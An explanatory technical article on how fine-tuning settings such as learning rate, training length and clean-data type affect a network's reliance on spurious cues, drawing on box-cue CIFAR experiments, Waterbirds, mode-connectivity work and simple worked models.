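# How fine-tuning settings trade robustness to spurious cues against accuracy on unshifted data

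## Spurious cues, clean data and the two accuracies

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in a model's training data but not in general. Most photographs of cows show grass, so an image classifier can score well by recognising grass, but it will fail on a cow standing on a beach. The core feature is the animal's shape, which predicts the label wherever someone uses the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Relying on spurious cues can do more harm in medicine. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays.

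Fine-tuning on a small dataset in which the spurious cue does not predict the label can reduce a model's reliance on that cue with little compute. The result depends on the fine-tuning settings, which can change the model too little to remove the reliance or so much that it loses features it needs.

A synthetic dataset makes both failures easy to measure. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) adds a box of 3×3 pixels to training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The box's position depends on the class, so a network can identify the class from either the photograph or the box. In the main comparison, between 60% and 90% of the training images have a box. Every box is in the correct position for its image's class, so the data contain no cue-conflicting examples (examples whose cue points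 to the wrong label). This first round of training uses 47,500 of the 50,000 training images. The other 2,500, all without boxes, serve as the clean set.

### Why the box wins

Networks trained by ordinary methods tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In its image test, each input was a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked above a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, and neither ensembles nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) changed that. On purely synthetic data, networks relied on a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy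 instead of complex features that allowed 100%.

Part of the explanation is that models can learn a spurious cue faster than the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that this happens early in training when, roughly, the cue's strength, discounted for how often it misleads, exceeds the core feature's strength. The paper also notes that the effect of this head start remains visible throughout training.

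Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the same preference through data compression. They treat a learner as if it chose the model with the lowest total cost L + N·D. Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A rule based on the cue has a small L. A rule based on the core feature has a larger L and, usually, a smaller D. Setting the two totals equal gives the point at which the core feature takes over:

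N > (L_core − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_core)

As the cue becomes more reliable, D_cue shrinks and the required amount of data grows. If every training image carried a correct box, D_cue would be zero and no amount of data would be enough. This is consistent with Lubana and colleagues' finding that, with a perfect correlation, their networks ignored the photographs entirely. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured, watermarked digits and found that the features networks used changed with the amount of data as predicted.

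The preference can depend on the strength of the spurious cue, though. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared training algorithms on digits with an added spurious pixel. Plain stochastic gradient descent did better than the newer Muon algorithm when the pixel was faint, but the order reversed as the pixel grew brighter.

A network that relies on a spurious cue may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a classifier on images of birds whose backgrounds usually indicated the class. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7% on the worse of its two classes, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The exception was the stacked images in which digit and vehicle were perfectly correlated, where they could not recover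 the vehicle well from the network's internal features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks learn the vehicle half even there, if the top ranks in a spectral analysis are taken as their main features. So fine-tuning usually starts from a network that has already learned features worth keeping.

### Clean sets and training settings

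Fine-tuning a network means continuing its training on new data, usually far less than it was first trained on. Here the new data are a clean set, a small dataset in which the cue does not predict the label. The literature uses two kinds, which are easy to confuse. In a cue-absent clean set, such as the 2,500 images without boxes, the cue never appears. In a cue-balanced clean set, the kind Kirichenko and colleagues use, the cue appears equally often with every label. A model that follows the cue will make mistakes on a cue-balanced set, but a cue-absent set has no cue for it to follow.

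Training proceeds in small updates. With stochastic gradient descent, in the notation of Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, each update has the form

w ← w − η·g

where w stands for the network's weights and g for the gradient of the loss, averaged over a small random batch of examples. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move, and the batch size is the number of examples in the batch. An epoch is one pass through the training data. A schedule lowers the learning rate as training goes on, either in steps or along a smooth curve such as a cosine. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero, so that the update becomes w ← w − η·(g + λw) for some small λ. Frozen layers are layers whose weights the updates leave alone; in last-layer retraining, for instance, only the final layer moves.

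Lubana and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs with a batch size of 256 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 40 and 80. For fine-tuning on the 2,500 clean images, they call a starting rate of 0.01 medium and 0.001 small. Epochs are a poor unit for comparing the two stages because, at a batch size of 256, an epoch takes 186 updates on 47,500 images but only 10 on 2,500.

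### Four test sets and how to read them

Accuracy on a single test set cannot show which feature a model uses, so Lubana and colleagues made four versions of the test images. The first has no boxes, and accuracy on it is the unshifted accuracy for this dataset. The second has the box in the position that matches the class. The third has the box in a random position, and accuracy on it is the randomised-cue accuracy. The fourth keeps the box where it was but replaces the photograph with a different one. The randomised-image accuracy is how often the model predicts the class signalled by the box on this fourth version, so lower is better.

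With ten equally common classes, the scores of some idealised models follow from arithmetic (all in per cent):

| Model | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the box | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Reads only the shape, without error | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Reads only the shape, right 75% of the time | 75 | 75 | 75 | 10 |
| Reads the box if there is one, otherwise the shape (75%) | 75 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

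A model that relies only on the box has to guess when there is no box, and is right one time in ten when the box is placed at random. If a model relies only on shape, its prediction for a random photograph matches the class indicated by the box one time in ten, however accurate the model is. This assumes that the photograph can come from any of the ten classes. If it always came from a class other than the one the box indicates, a model that classified every shape correctly would score 0. The lowest randomised-image accuracies that Lubana and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 are between 8% and 9%, which fits drawing photographs from all ten classes.

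The model in the bottom row of the table is the dangerous one, because only the two randomised tests expose its flaw. On images without boxes, it scores the same as the model that relies on shape alone and gets 75%, and with matching boxes it scores higher. The training data naturally produces such a model, because some images have a box and others can be classified only by shape.

Real networks fall between relying only on the box and relying only on the shape. Suppose a model follows the box on half of the images that have one and otherwise classifies by shape with 75% accuracy. It would score 87.5% with matching boxes, 42.5% with random boxes and 55% with random images. This estimate is only good for a first look at a row of results, because networks seem to add up evidence from different features rather than switch between them. On bird images, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's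 output scores were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone.

### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers can't add or remove a natural background at will, so work on more realistic data mostly uses a different measure, worst-group accuracy. This is the lowest accuracy among groups of examples, with one group for each combination of label and cue value.

The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind stand against the matching background, water or land. That leaves four very unequal groups:

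| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The average can be this much higher because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a fall in accuracy on them from 100% to 60% lowers the average by less than half a point.

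### Two kinds of cost

Methods that make a model more robust often lower some other measure of its accuracy. There are two kinds of drop, and only one means that the model has become worse.

In the box-cue tests, the drop that matters is in accuracy on images without boxes. Ignoring boxes can't lower accuracy on these images, so a drop means the model has become worse at recognizing shapes. Lubana and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the small clean set with large learning rates produced good invariance to the box but often rather poor accuracy without it. They attributed this to large updates making fine-tuning much like training from scratch, for which 2,500 images are too few. The drop in accuracy comes from lost features, and a better procedure could in principle avoid it.

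On group benchmarks, average accuracy falls on the original distribution, where the cue still helps. A Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background is right on both large groups and wrong on both small ones, which gives an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A classifier that uses only the bird and is right 94% of the time in every group has a lower average, 94%, because it ignores a useful cue. No training procedure can recover all of the difference unless the model gets better at recognizing birds. Marty and colleagues argue more generally that when the cue carries information that the core feature lacks, the most predictive model uses both, and with enough data a learner will end up using both.

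The size of this second loss of accuracy depends on how one takes the average. The Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). An unweighted average over those images would give the background-only classifier 50%, and robustness would then appear to raise accuracy by a large amount instead of lowering it. Actual losses tend to be small. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), retraining with more weight on suspected minority examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the two majority groups lost between one and two points, though this was a single run on one dataset.

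Accuracy can fall for a third reason, which *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows with a linear model that has two core features, z₁ and z₂. The true target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training selects the model with the smallest weights among all those that fit this example.

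- Without the cue, the result is the prediction 2z₁, which ignores z₂.
- With the cue, the smallest weights are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and the prediction z₁ + s works out to 2z₁ + αz₂.

For any α between 0 and 4, the model that uses the cue is more accurate about z₂, a feature that did not vary in training. Removing the cue therefore raises the error, even though the cue adds no information and its removal damages no core feature. Removal lowers the error when α is below 0 or above 4, and makes no difference at 0 or 4. Khani and Liang prove that removing a cue can raise the error even when the cue is balanced across labels. Their theory covers linear regression with fewer examples than features, and their experiments with convolutional networks on faces and online comments agree with it. A drop in average accuracy after a cue is removed is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model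 has lost useful features.

### Comparing settings on a trade-off curve

With two measures, there is often no single best setting. One setting beats another only if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting beats form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) use the same definition for fairness and accuracy in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*.

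Suppose four learning rates give these made-up results on the box-cue data:

| Setting | Unshifted accuracy | Randomised-cue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 65 |
| C | 68 | 60 |
| D | 67 | 67 |

B beats C on both accuracies, so C is not on the curve. A, B and D are, and the choice among them depends on how likely the cue is to mislead in use. A new method improves on the curve if it reaches a point that none of these settings matches, say 74 and 70. Beating A on randomised-cue accuracy alone would prove little, since a higher learning rate already does that.

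Comparing the two columns also distinguishes reliance on the box from feature loss. A model that ignores the box has the same score in both, as D does. The gap between the columns, 55 points for A and 5 for B, shows how much a misleading box lowers accuracy. Feature loss lowers the unshifted score, and the gap can shrink to zero while both scores fall towards 10%.

Small differences between points may be noise. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, so a measured accuracy of 80% on that group has a standard error of about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. Lubana and colleagues average their main results over three runs.

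## Why a cue can survive fine-tuning on clean data

Gradient descent moves a weight only when moving it would change the loss on the training examples. If a clean set contains no cue, weights that respond only to the cue have no effect on that loss, and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. A made-up model with two weights shows this, and why a cue-balanced clean set works differently.

### A model with two weights

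Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1. The core feature x_n always equals the label. The cue x_c is +1 or −1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The model predicts the sign of w_n·x_n + w_c·x_c, so its margin

m = y(w_n·x_n + w_c·x_c)

is positive when the prediction is right. Earlier training on data with the cue has left a weight of 1 on the core feature (w_n) and a weight of 3 on the cue (w_c). Without the cue, the margin is 1 and every prediction is right. When the cue points to the wrong label, the margin is 1 − 3 = −2 and the prediction is wrong. The model therefore has an unshifted accuracy of 100% and a randomised-cue accuracy of 50%.

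Fine-tuning lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m). The gradient of this loss on the cue weight is

−y·x_c / (1 + e^m)

In a cue-absent clean set, x_c is 0 and so is the gradient. A higher learning rate only multiplies zero by a larger number.

In a cue-balanced clean set, the cue matches the label half the time. Those examples have a margin of 4 and a gradient of −0.018, a very slight push towards a larger cue weight. The other half have a margin of −2 and a gradient of +0.881. The average is about +0.43, so each update lowers the cue weight. At a learning rate of 0.01, following the average gradient, the two clean sets compare as follows:

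| | Cue-absent | Cue-balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on w_c at the start | 0 | +0.43 |
| Gradient on w_n at the start | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Updates until w_n exceeds w_c | about 1,900 | about 290 |
| w_c at that point | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Training on the cue-absent set eventually makes this model robust because w_n keeps growing. Once w_n passes 3, the core feature outweighs a misleading cue and randomised-cue accuracy reaches 100%, although the cue weight has not changed. This takes about 1,900 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 190 at 0.1, so the learning rate affects robustness even where it has no effect on w_c. Stronger cues take many more updates to outweigh because the gradient on w_n shrinks as the margin rises. A cue weight of 6 would take about 41,000 updates at a rate of 0.01. On the cue-balanced set, w_c keeps falling after the crossover and reaches about 0.25 after 10,000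 updates.

Weight decay shrinks any weight that the training data do not keep large, but at usual settings it is far too slow to remove the cue. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, each update multiplies a weight that receives no gradient from the data by 0.999999. After 1,000 updates, which is 100 epochs on 2,500 images at a batch size of 256, the cue weight has shrunk by about 0.1%, to 2.997. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next. With momentum of 0.9, the value Lubana and colleagues used in their first round of training, the weight would shrink by about 1%.

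### Features that share weights

In a deep network, few weights respond to the cue alone. We can illustrate the possible effect of this by adding to the model a shared weight v that multiplies both features, so that it computes v(a·x_n + b·x_c). The effective weights on the core feature and the cue are then va and vb. If training starts from v = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, these begin at 1 and 3, as before.

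On a cue-absent set, the gradient on b is still zero. But fine-tuning now raises the margin by increasing both a and v, and increasing v also strengthens the cue. The cue's effective weight grows from 3 to 9 before the core feature outweighs it, which takes about 52,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. So fine-tuning on images without a cue can make a model more sensitive to that cue.

Sharing can also weaken the cue. If the shared unit responds to the core feature with the wrong sign (a is negative), the first updates lower v, and the cue's effective weight falls with it. A real network has many shared units, and the overall change in the cue's influence is the sum of these side effects. The gradient is exactly zero only for weights that affect nothing but the response to the cue.

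The cue also usually isn't confined to one part of the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) found that shortcut learning in vision models was spread throughout the network. Shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the spurious cue, and deep layers mostly to forgetting the core feature.

### What counts as the same mechanism

Weights are therefore a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has changed what a network relies on. Lubana and colleagues (2023) instead compare networks by their behaviour. They treat each input as the product of independent factors, such as the object in the photograph and the position of the box. A network is invariant to a change in one factor if its average loss stays the same when that factor changes at random and the rest stay fixed. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the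 same set of changes. Testing one factor at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two changes is also invariant to both together.

A network that uses only the box is invariant to a new photograph but not to a new box position. The reverse is true of a network that uses only the shape, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar. However, this definition is all-or-nothing. In the two-weight model, the cue still changes the loss after w_n passes 3 but no longer changes any prediction, so the robust model is, by the strict definition, mechanistically similar to the one that failed half the time. In practice, Lubana and colleagues compare accuracies on their four test sets, which can show partial changes.

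### Loss barriers

Their second idea is geometric. Take two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, and move from one to the other in a straight line:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_A + t·θ_B, with t running from 0 to 1

*BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between two networks with about the same loss, which is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights minus the average of the losses at its ends. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 0.9 between them, the barrier is 0.8. Networks with a barrier near zero are linearly connected.

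A barrier can be an artefact of how a network orders its neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different set of weights that computes the same function, yet a straight line between the two sets of weights can still cross a region of high loss. Researchers therefore try to match the neurons of two networks before they look for a barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that other transformations, such as certain rotations of the weights, also preserve the function, so reordering may not be enough. Lubana and colleagues considered only reordering, arguing that ordinary training rarely reaches solutions related by the other symmetries.

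This worry is smaller for fine-tuning than for networks trained separately. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), networks that branch off from a common early stage of training can often be linearly connected, while a straight line between independently trained networks often meets a severe barrier. A fine-tuned network starts from the weights it is compared with, so a barrier between the two is more informative.

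Two networks that rely on different mechanisms can still be connected by a path of low-loss weights. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, once on images with boxes and once on images without. They could join the two networks by a curve along which accuracy stayed high, but not by a straight line, even after reordering the neurons. Networks along the curve also differed in how they responded when the box or the photograph changed.

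### The conjecture and what supports it

Lubana and colleagues conjectured from such results that if two networks fit the same dataset and have the same invariances, a straight line of low loss connects them once their neurons are matched to account for symmetries of the architecture. If no such line exists, the conjecture implies that the networks are mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they have different invariances.

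What they prove concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The data contain features that predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes. The argument goes as follows:

1. If two such networks have zero loss and are linearly connected, each neuron in one must be active on the same inputs as its counterpart in the other.
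2. A network trained by gradient descent relies only on the simplest predictive feature in its data. This step restates earlier work on simplicity bias.
3. Features of different complexity activate neurons with different frequencies, so no reordering can match the neurons of a network that uses one feature with those of a network that uses the other.

It follows that networks relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected. Lubana and colleagues present this as verifying the conjecture in the simple setting, but the conjecture is the converse, that networks separated by a barrier rely on different mechanisms. A proof would have to show that networks with the same mechanisms can always be linearly connected, if necessary after reordering their neurons. Their evidence for this is mainly experimental. With 512 hidden neurons and 50,000 synthetic examples, they could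 connect networks that relied on the same feature but not networks that relied on different features. Connecting networks that relied on the complex feature required reordering the neurons.

### Fine-tuning with different learning rates

In the test closest to practice, Lubana and colleagues trained two larger networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on CIFAR-10 images with boxes. They then fine-tuned each network for another 100 epochs on the original images, which have no boxes. They started with a large, medium or small learning rate and lowered it on the same schedule as in the first round of training. Finally, they measured accuracy on each of the four versions of the test images, using weights along the straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning.

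Fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate left the networks linearly connected to the originals on images with boxes, and they responded to randomised boxes and randomised photographs much as they had before. With a large rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned networks were clearly invariant to the box. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position both depended on the class, and on photographs joined to pictures of clothing that gave away the class, although the rate needed to produce a barrier could vary.

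So 100 epochs on images without boxes could leave reliance on the box largely in place. This was not for lack of clean data, because the fine-tuning here used the original dataset and not the small clean set of 2,500 images. (On the small set, the outcome at a medium rate depends on how common boxes were in the first round of training.)

In one exception to the effect of the learning rate, barriers appeared and behaviour changed even with a small rate. This happened when every training image had carried a correct box. Lubana and colleagues explain that these networks did not use the photographs, so they had no useful features to carry over to images without boxes and had to learn new ones. Because the fine-tuned network responds to photographs and the original did not, the two differ under the definition of mechanistic similarity, even if the fine-tuned network still uses the box.

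The experiment also does not show whether the barrier causes the change in behaviour, because a large learning rate moves the weights further and could produce both independently. Lubana and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning must cross a loss barrier when the desired mechanism differs in complexity from the spurious one. However, they judge connectivity on images with boxes, and cue-absent fine-tuning never computes the loss on those images. A barrier measured there reflects how much the network has changed, but it cannot directly block the updates. The lack of a gradient from those images is a simpler explanation of why small learning rates fail. Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates a barrier on purpose, so it tests the link between barrier and behaviour more directly.

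### Why a missing barrier proves little

The results do not establish the converse, that linearly connected networks must share their mechanisms. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues made that claim in an earlier workshop paper, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, but in their 2023 paper they make a weaker conjecture and accept that mechanistically dissimilar models can be linearly connected.

The two-weight model is a counterexample. Suppose the cue matches the label in every training example. A model with weights (10, 0) uses only the core feature, and one with weights (0, 10) uses only the cue. The margin is 10 everywhere on the line between them, including the midpoint (5, 5), so there is no barrier between two models that rely on entirely different features. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear systems in general, but they regard such exceptions as mainly theoretical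 for neural networks, where training tends to pick up all features of equal complexity together.

Later work has qualified the conjecture more than it has tested it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, still calls it a conjecture and warns that networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) says earlier work has shown a link between missing connectivity and reliance on different attributes, which is a stronger statement than the evidence for the general claim supports. It also derives new theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails.

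The most relevant recent measurements, in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compare which test examples networks get right, both among linearly connected networks and between separate groups of them. The results suggest that whether two networks can be interpolated is only loosely related to how similarly they behave. This does not refute the conjecture, because agreeing on ordinary test examples is different from sharing invariances, but it makes connectivity a doubtful substitute for testing the cue directly.

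### Separate clusters among text classifiers

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides independent support from a language task. The study used 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. A common shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the doctor".

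*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), the source of these models, had already reported that their accuracy on such pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers between every two models and sorted the models into two clusters, using only the loss on ordinary data. The clusters turned out to differ in how far they relied on word overlap:

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
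|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the misleading pairs, so even the better cluster relied heavily on the shortcut. Still, a half-point difference on ordinary data accompanied a difference of more than 20 points on the diagnostic test.

Juneja and colleagues also tracked the models during training on a second task, detecting duplicate questions. Some models near the border between clusters drifted towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly fixed there. Longer training on the same data therefore did not help the models that relied most on the shortcut. However, the data was not clean, and no examples were chosen to discourage the shortcut.

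Other results in the same paper are less favourable. On the duplicate-question task, the clusters' scores on scrambled questions differed only slightly, at 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a grammar task, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial barriers. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had similar-sized barriers but no clear clusters. Distance between the weights also separated the BERT models about as well as barriers did, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that distance may be what matters. That would also fit the box experiments, where the networks with barriers were mostly those that a large learning rate had moved furthest.

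### Old abilities beneath new behaviour

A change in behaviour can mislead, because fine-tuning may change a network's answers without removing the computation that produced the old ones. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) examined this in small language models that counted letters in strings, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. In one setting, they pretrained a model to count the letter a, and almost never b. They then fine-tuned it to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one.

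The evidence suggests that fine-tuning left the network's mechanism for counting a's largely intact and added what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper around it. The fine-tuning learning rates were a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At the lower rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could still read off the number of a's. At the higher rate, the probe's accuracy dropped in this setting, so larger updates did more damage to the original mechanism.

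Further training also brought old abilities back. When pretraining had covered both letters well, a model fine-tuned for 10,000 updates to count b relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 updates. When pretraining had hardly covered b, relearning took about 3,000 updates. A model pretrained to count b and then taught to count a needed 4,500 updates and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

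This study shows that a network can behave well after fine-tuning while an older mechanism remains intact. A network that has stopped following a cue might therefore quickly start following it again if the cue predicts the label in later training data. The study does not directly show what happens to a cue during fine-tuning on clean data, because its spurious relation is in the fine-tuning data, whereas a box cue comes from the first round of training.

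Jain and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained to write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. With the protocol that suppressed twists most, 12% of stories had a twist before retraining, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. At the higher learning rate, 30 updates of retraining raised this to 56%, compared with 31% for the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 updates. The percentages are noisy, and under another protocol the share fell from 88% to 50% between 30 and 300 updates. But under every protocol and at both learning rates, the share after 30 updates was between 44% and 88%, above the control's 31%.

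## How learning rate, training length and amount of clean data change the outcome

Lubana and colleagues (2023) measured how much the learning rate matters when clean data are scarce. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images, of which 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% contained a box. They then fine-tuned the whole networks on 2,500 clean images without boxes, starting at the medium learning rate (0.01) or the small one (0.001) and lowering it on a cosine schedule.

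### Medium and small learning rates

The accuracies on the four versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, were as follows:

| Training images with a box | Learning rate | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 60% | 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| 70% | 0.001 | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
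| 80% | 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |

The small learning rate left the networks close to the dangerous model described earlier, which uses the box if there is one and the shape otherwise. The medium rate did little better when 60% of the training images had a box, but much better when 90% did, with randomised-cue accuracy of 49.6% compared with 15.3% at the small rate.

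Even that network relied on the box. A matching box raised its accuracy from 67.2% to 95.4%, and it scored 46.6% on randomised images, where a model that ignores the box would score 10%.

Accuracy on the randomised images gives a rough estimate of p, the share of images on which a network follows the box. If the network agrees with the box only by chance, one time in ten, on the rest, its accuracy in percent is 100p + 10(1 − p). By this estimate, the networks fine-tuned at the small rate followed the box on about 90% of images, however common boxes had been. At the medium rate, the share fell from 82% to 76%, 60% and 41% as boxes became more common in the first round.

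Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to the medium rate of 0.01 showed no trade-off. Across twelve comparisons on CIFAR-10 and the two other datasets Lubana and colleagues tested, the medium rate gave higher randomised-cue accuracy in all twelve and higher unshifted accuracy in ten. In the other two, its unshifted accuracy was lower by 0.1 and 0.2 points, well within the noise on 10,000 test images. A rate of 0.001 was too low, and any loss of unshifted accuracy from raising the rate must begin above 0.01.

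### Two harder datasets

The other datasets were CIFAR-100 with its coloured boxes, which has 100 classes, and Dominoes, the CIFAR-10 photographs joined to pictures of clothing. The results at the lowest and highest cue frequencies were:

| Dataset | Training images with the cue | Learning rate | No cue | Matching cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 0.01 | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
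| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 0.001 | 43.1 | 99.6 | 10.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 0.01 | 25.2 | 79.2 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 0.001 | 24.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 30.9 |
| Dominoes | 60% | 0.01 | 77.4 | 96.8 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
| Dominoes | 60% | 0.001 | 76.4 | 96.9 | 37.5 | 62.4 |
| Dominoes | 90% | 0.01 | 68.8 | 95.1 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| Dominoes | 90% | 0.001 | 67.3 | 95.2 | 31.2 | 65.6 |

On CIFAR-100, neither learning rate came near to making the networks robust. In the last CIFAR-100 row, the small rate cut accuracy with matching cues to 39.4%, even though a small rate should change a network least. Lubana and colleagues do not explain why. That row also has the lowest randomised-image accuracy of the four CIFAR-100 rows, which would normally be a good sign, but it has the lowest randomised-cue accuracy too. The network had partly lost the ability to use the cue without learning to rely on the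 image instead. Randomised-image accuracy is therefore not a safe measure of robustness by itself.

### Why the medium rate does more when boxes are common

Surprisingly, the networks with the worst training data ended up the most robust on CIFAR-10. Lubana and colleagues do not discuss this, but the number of box-free images in the first round may explain it. When 60% of the images had a box, the network had already trained on 19,000 images without one, so the clean set added only 13% to that number. When 90% had a box, it had trained on 4,750 without one, and the clean set added 53%.

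The second network therefore had much more to learn from the clean images. Going by the results at the small learning rate, it started out misclassifying roughly 35 of every 100 unfamiliar photographs, against about 24 for the first network. More mistakes produce larger gradients, and weaker shape features need more rebuilding, which changes some of the weights that the response to the box also uses. The extreme case fits this account, since networks whose training images all had a correct box changed their behaviour even at a small learning rate.

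This account is incomplete, though. At the small learning rate, randomised-cue accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not rise as boxes became more common, so the larger gradients seem to matter only when the steps are long enough. On Dominoes, the effect is missing even at the medium rate. Randomised-cue accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% of unshifted accuracy at all four cue frequencies, although the networks had just as few cue-free photographs to learn from. The Dominoes cue, a clothing picture, is much more complex than a box of nine pixels, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that difference.

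### The missing results at large rates

The settings that matter most for the trade-off are missing from these tables. Lubana and colleagues left out the results for large learning rates because accuracy without the cue was often rather poor, despite good invariance. In the abstract of their earlier workshop paper, they had claimed that plain fine-tuning cannot induce the relevant invariances, without giving figures or mentioning the learning rate. In the 2023 paper, they limit the claim to small and moderate rates.

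The nearest published guide to the cost is a network that never had a first round. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on the same 2,500 images for 100 epochs, with a rate that started at 0.1 and followed a cosine curve:

| Dataset | No cue | Matching cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 1.19 |
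| Dominoes | 48.5 | 31 | 31 | 10.8 |

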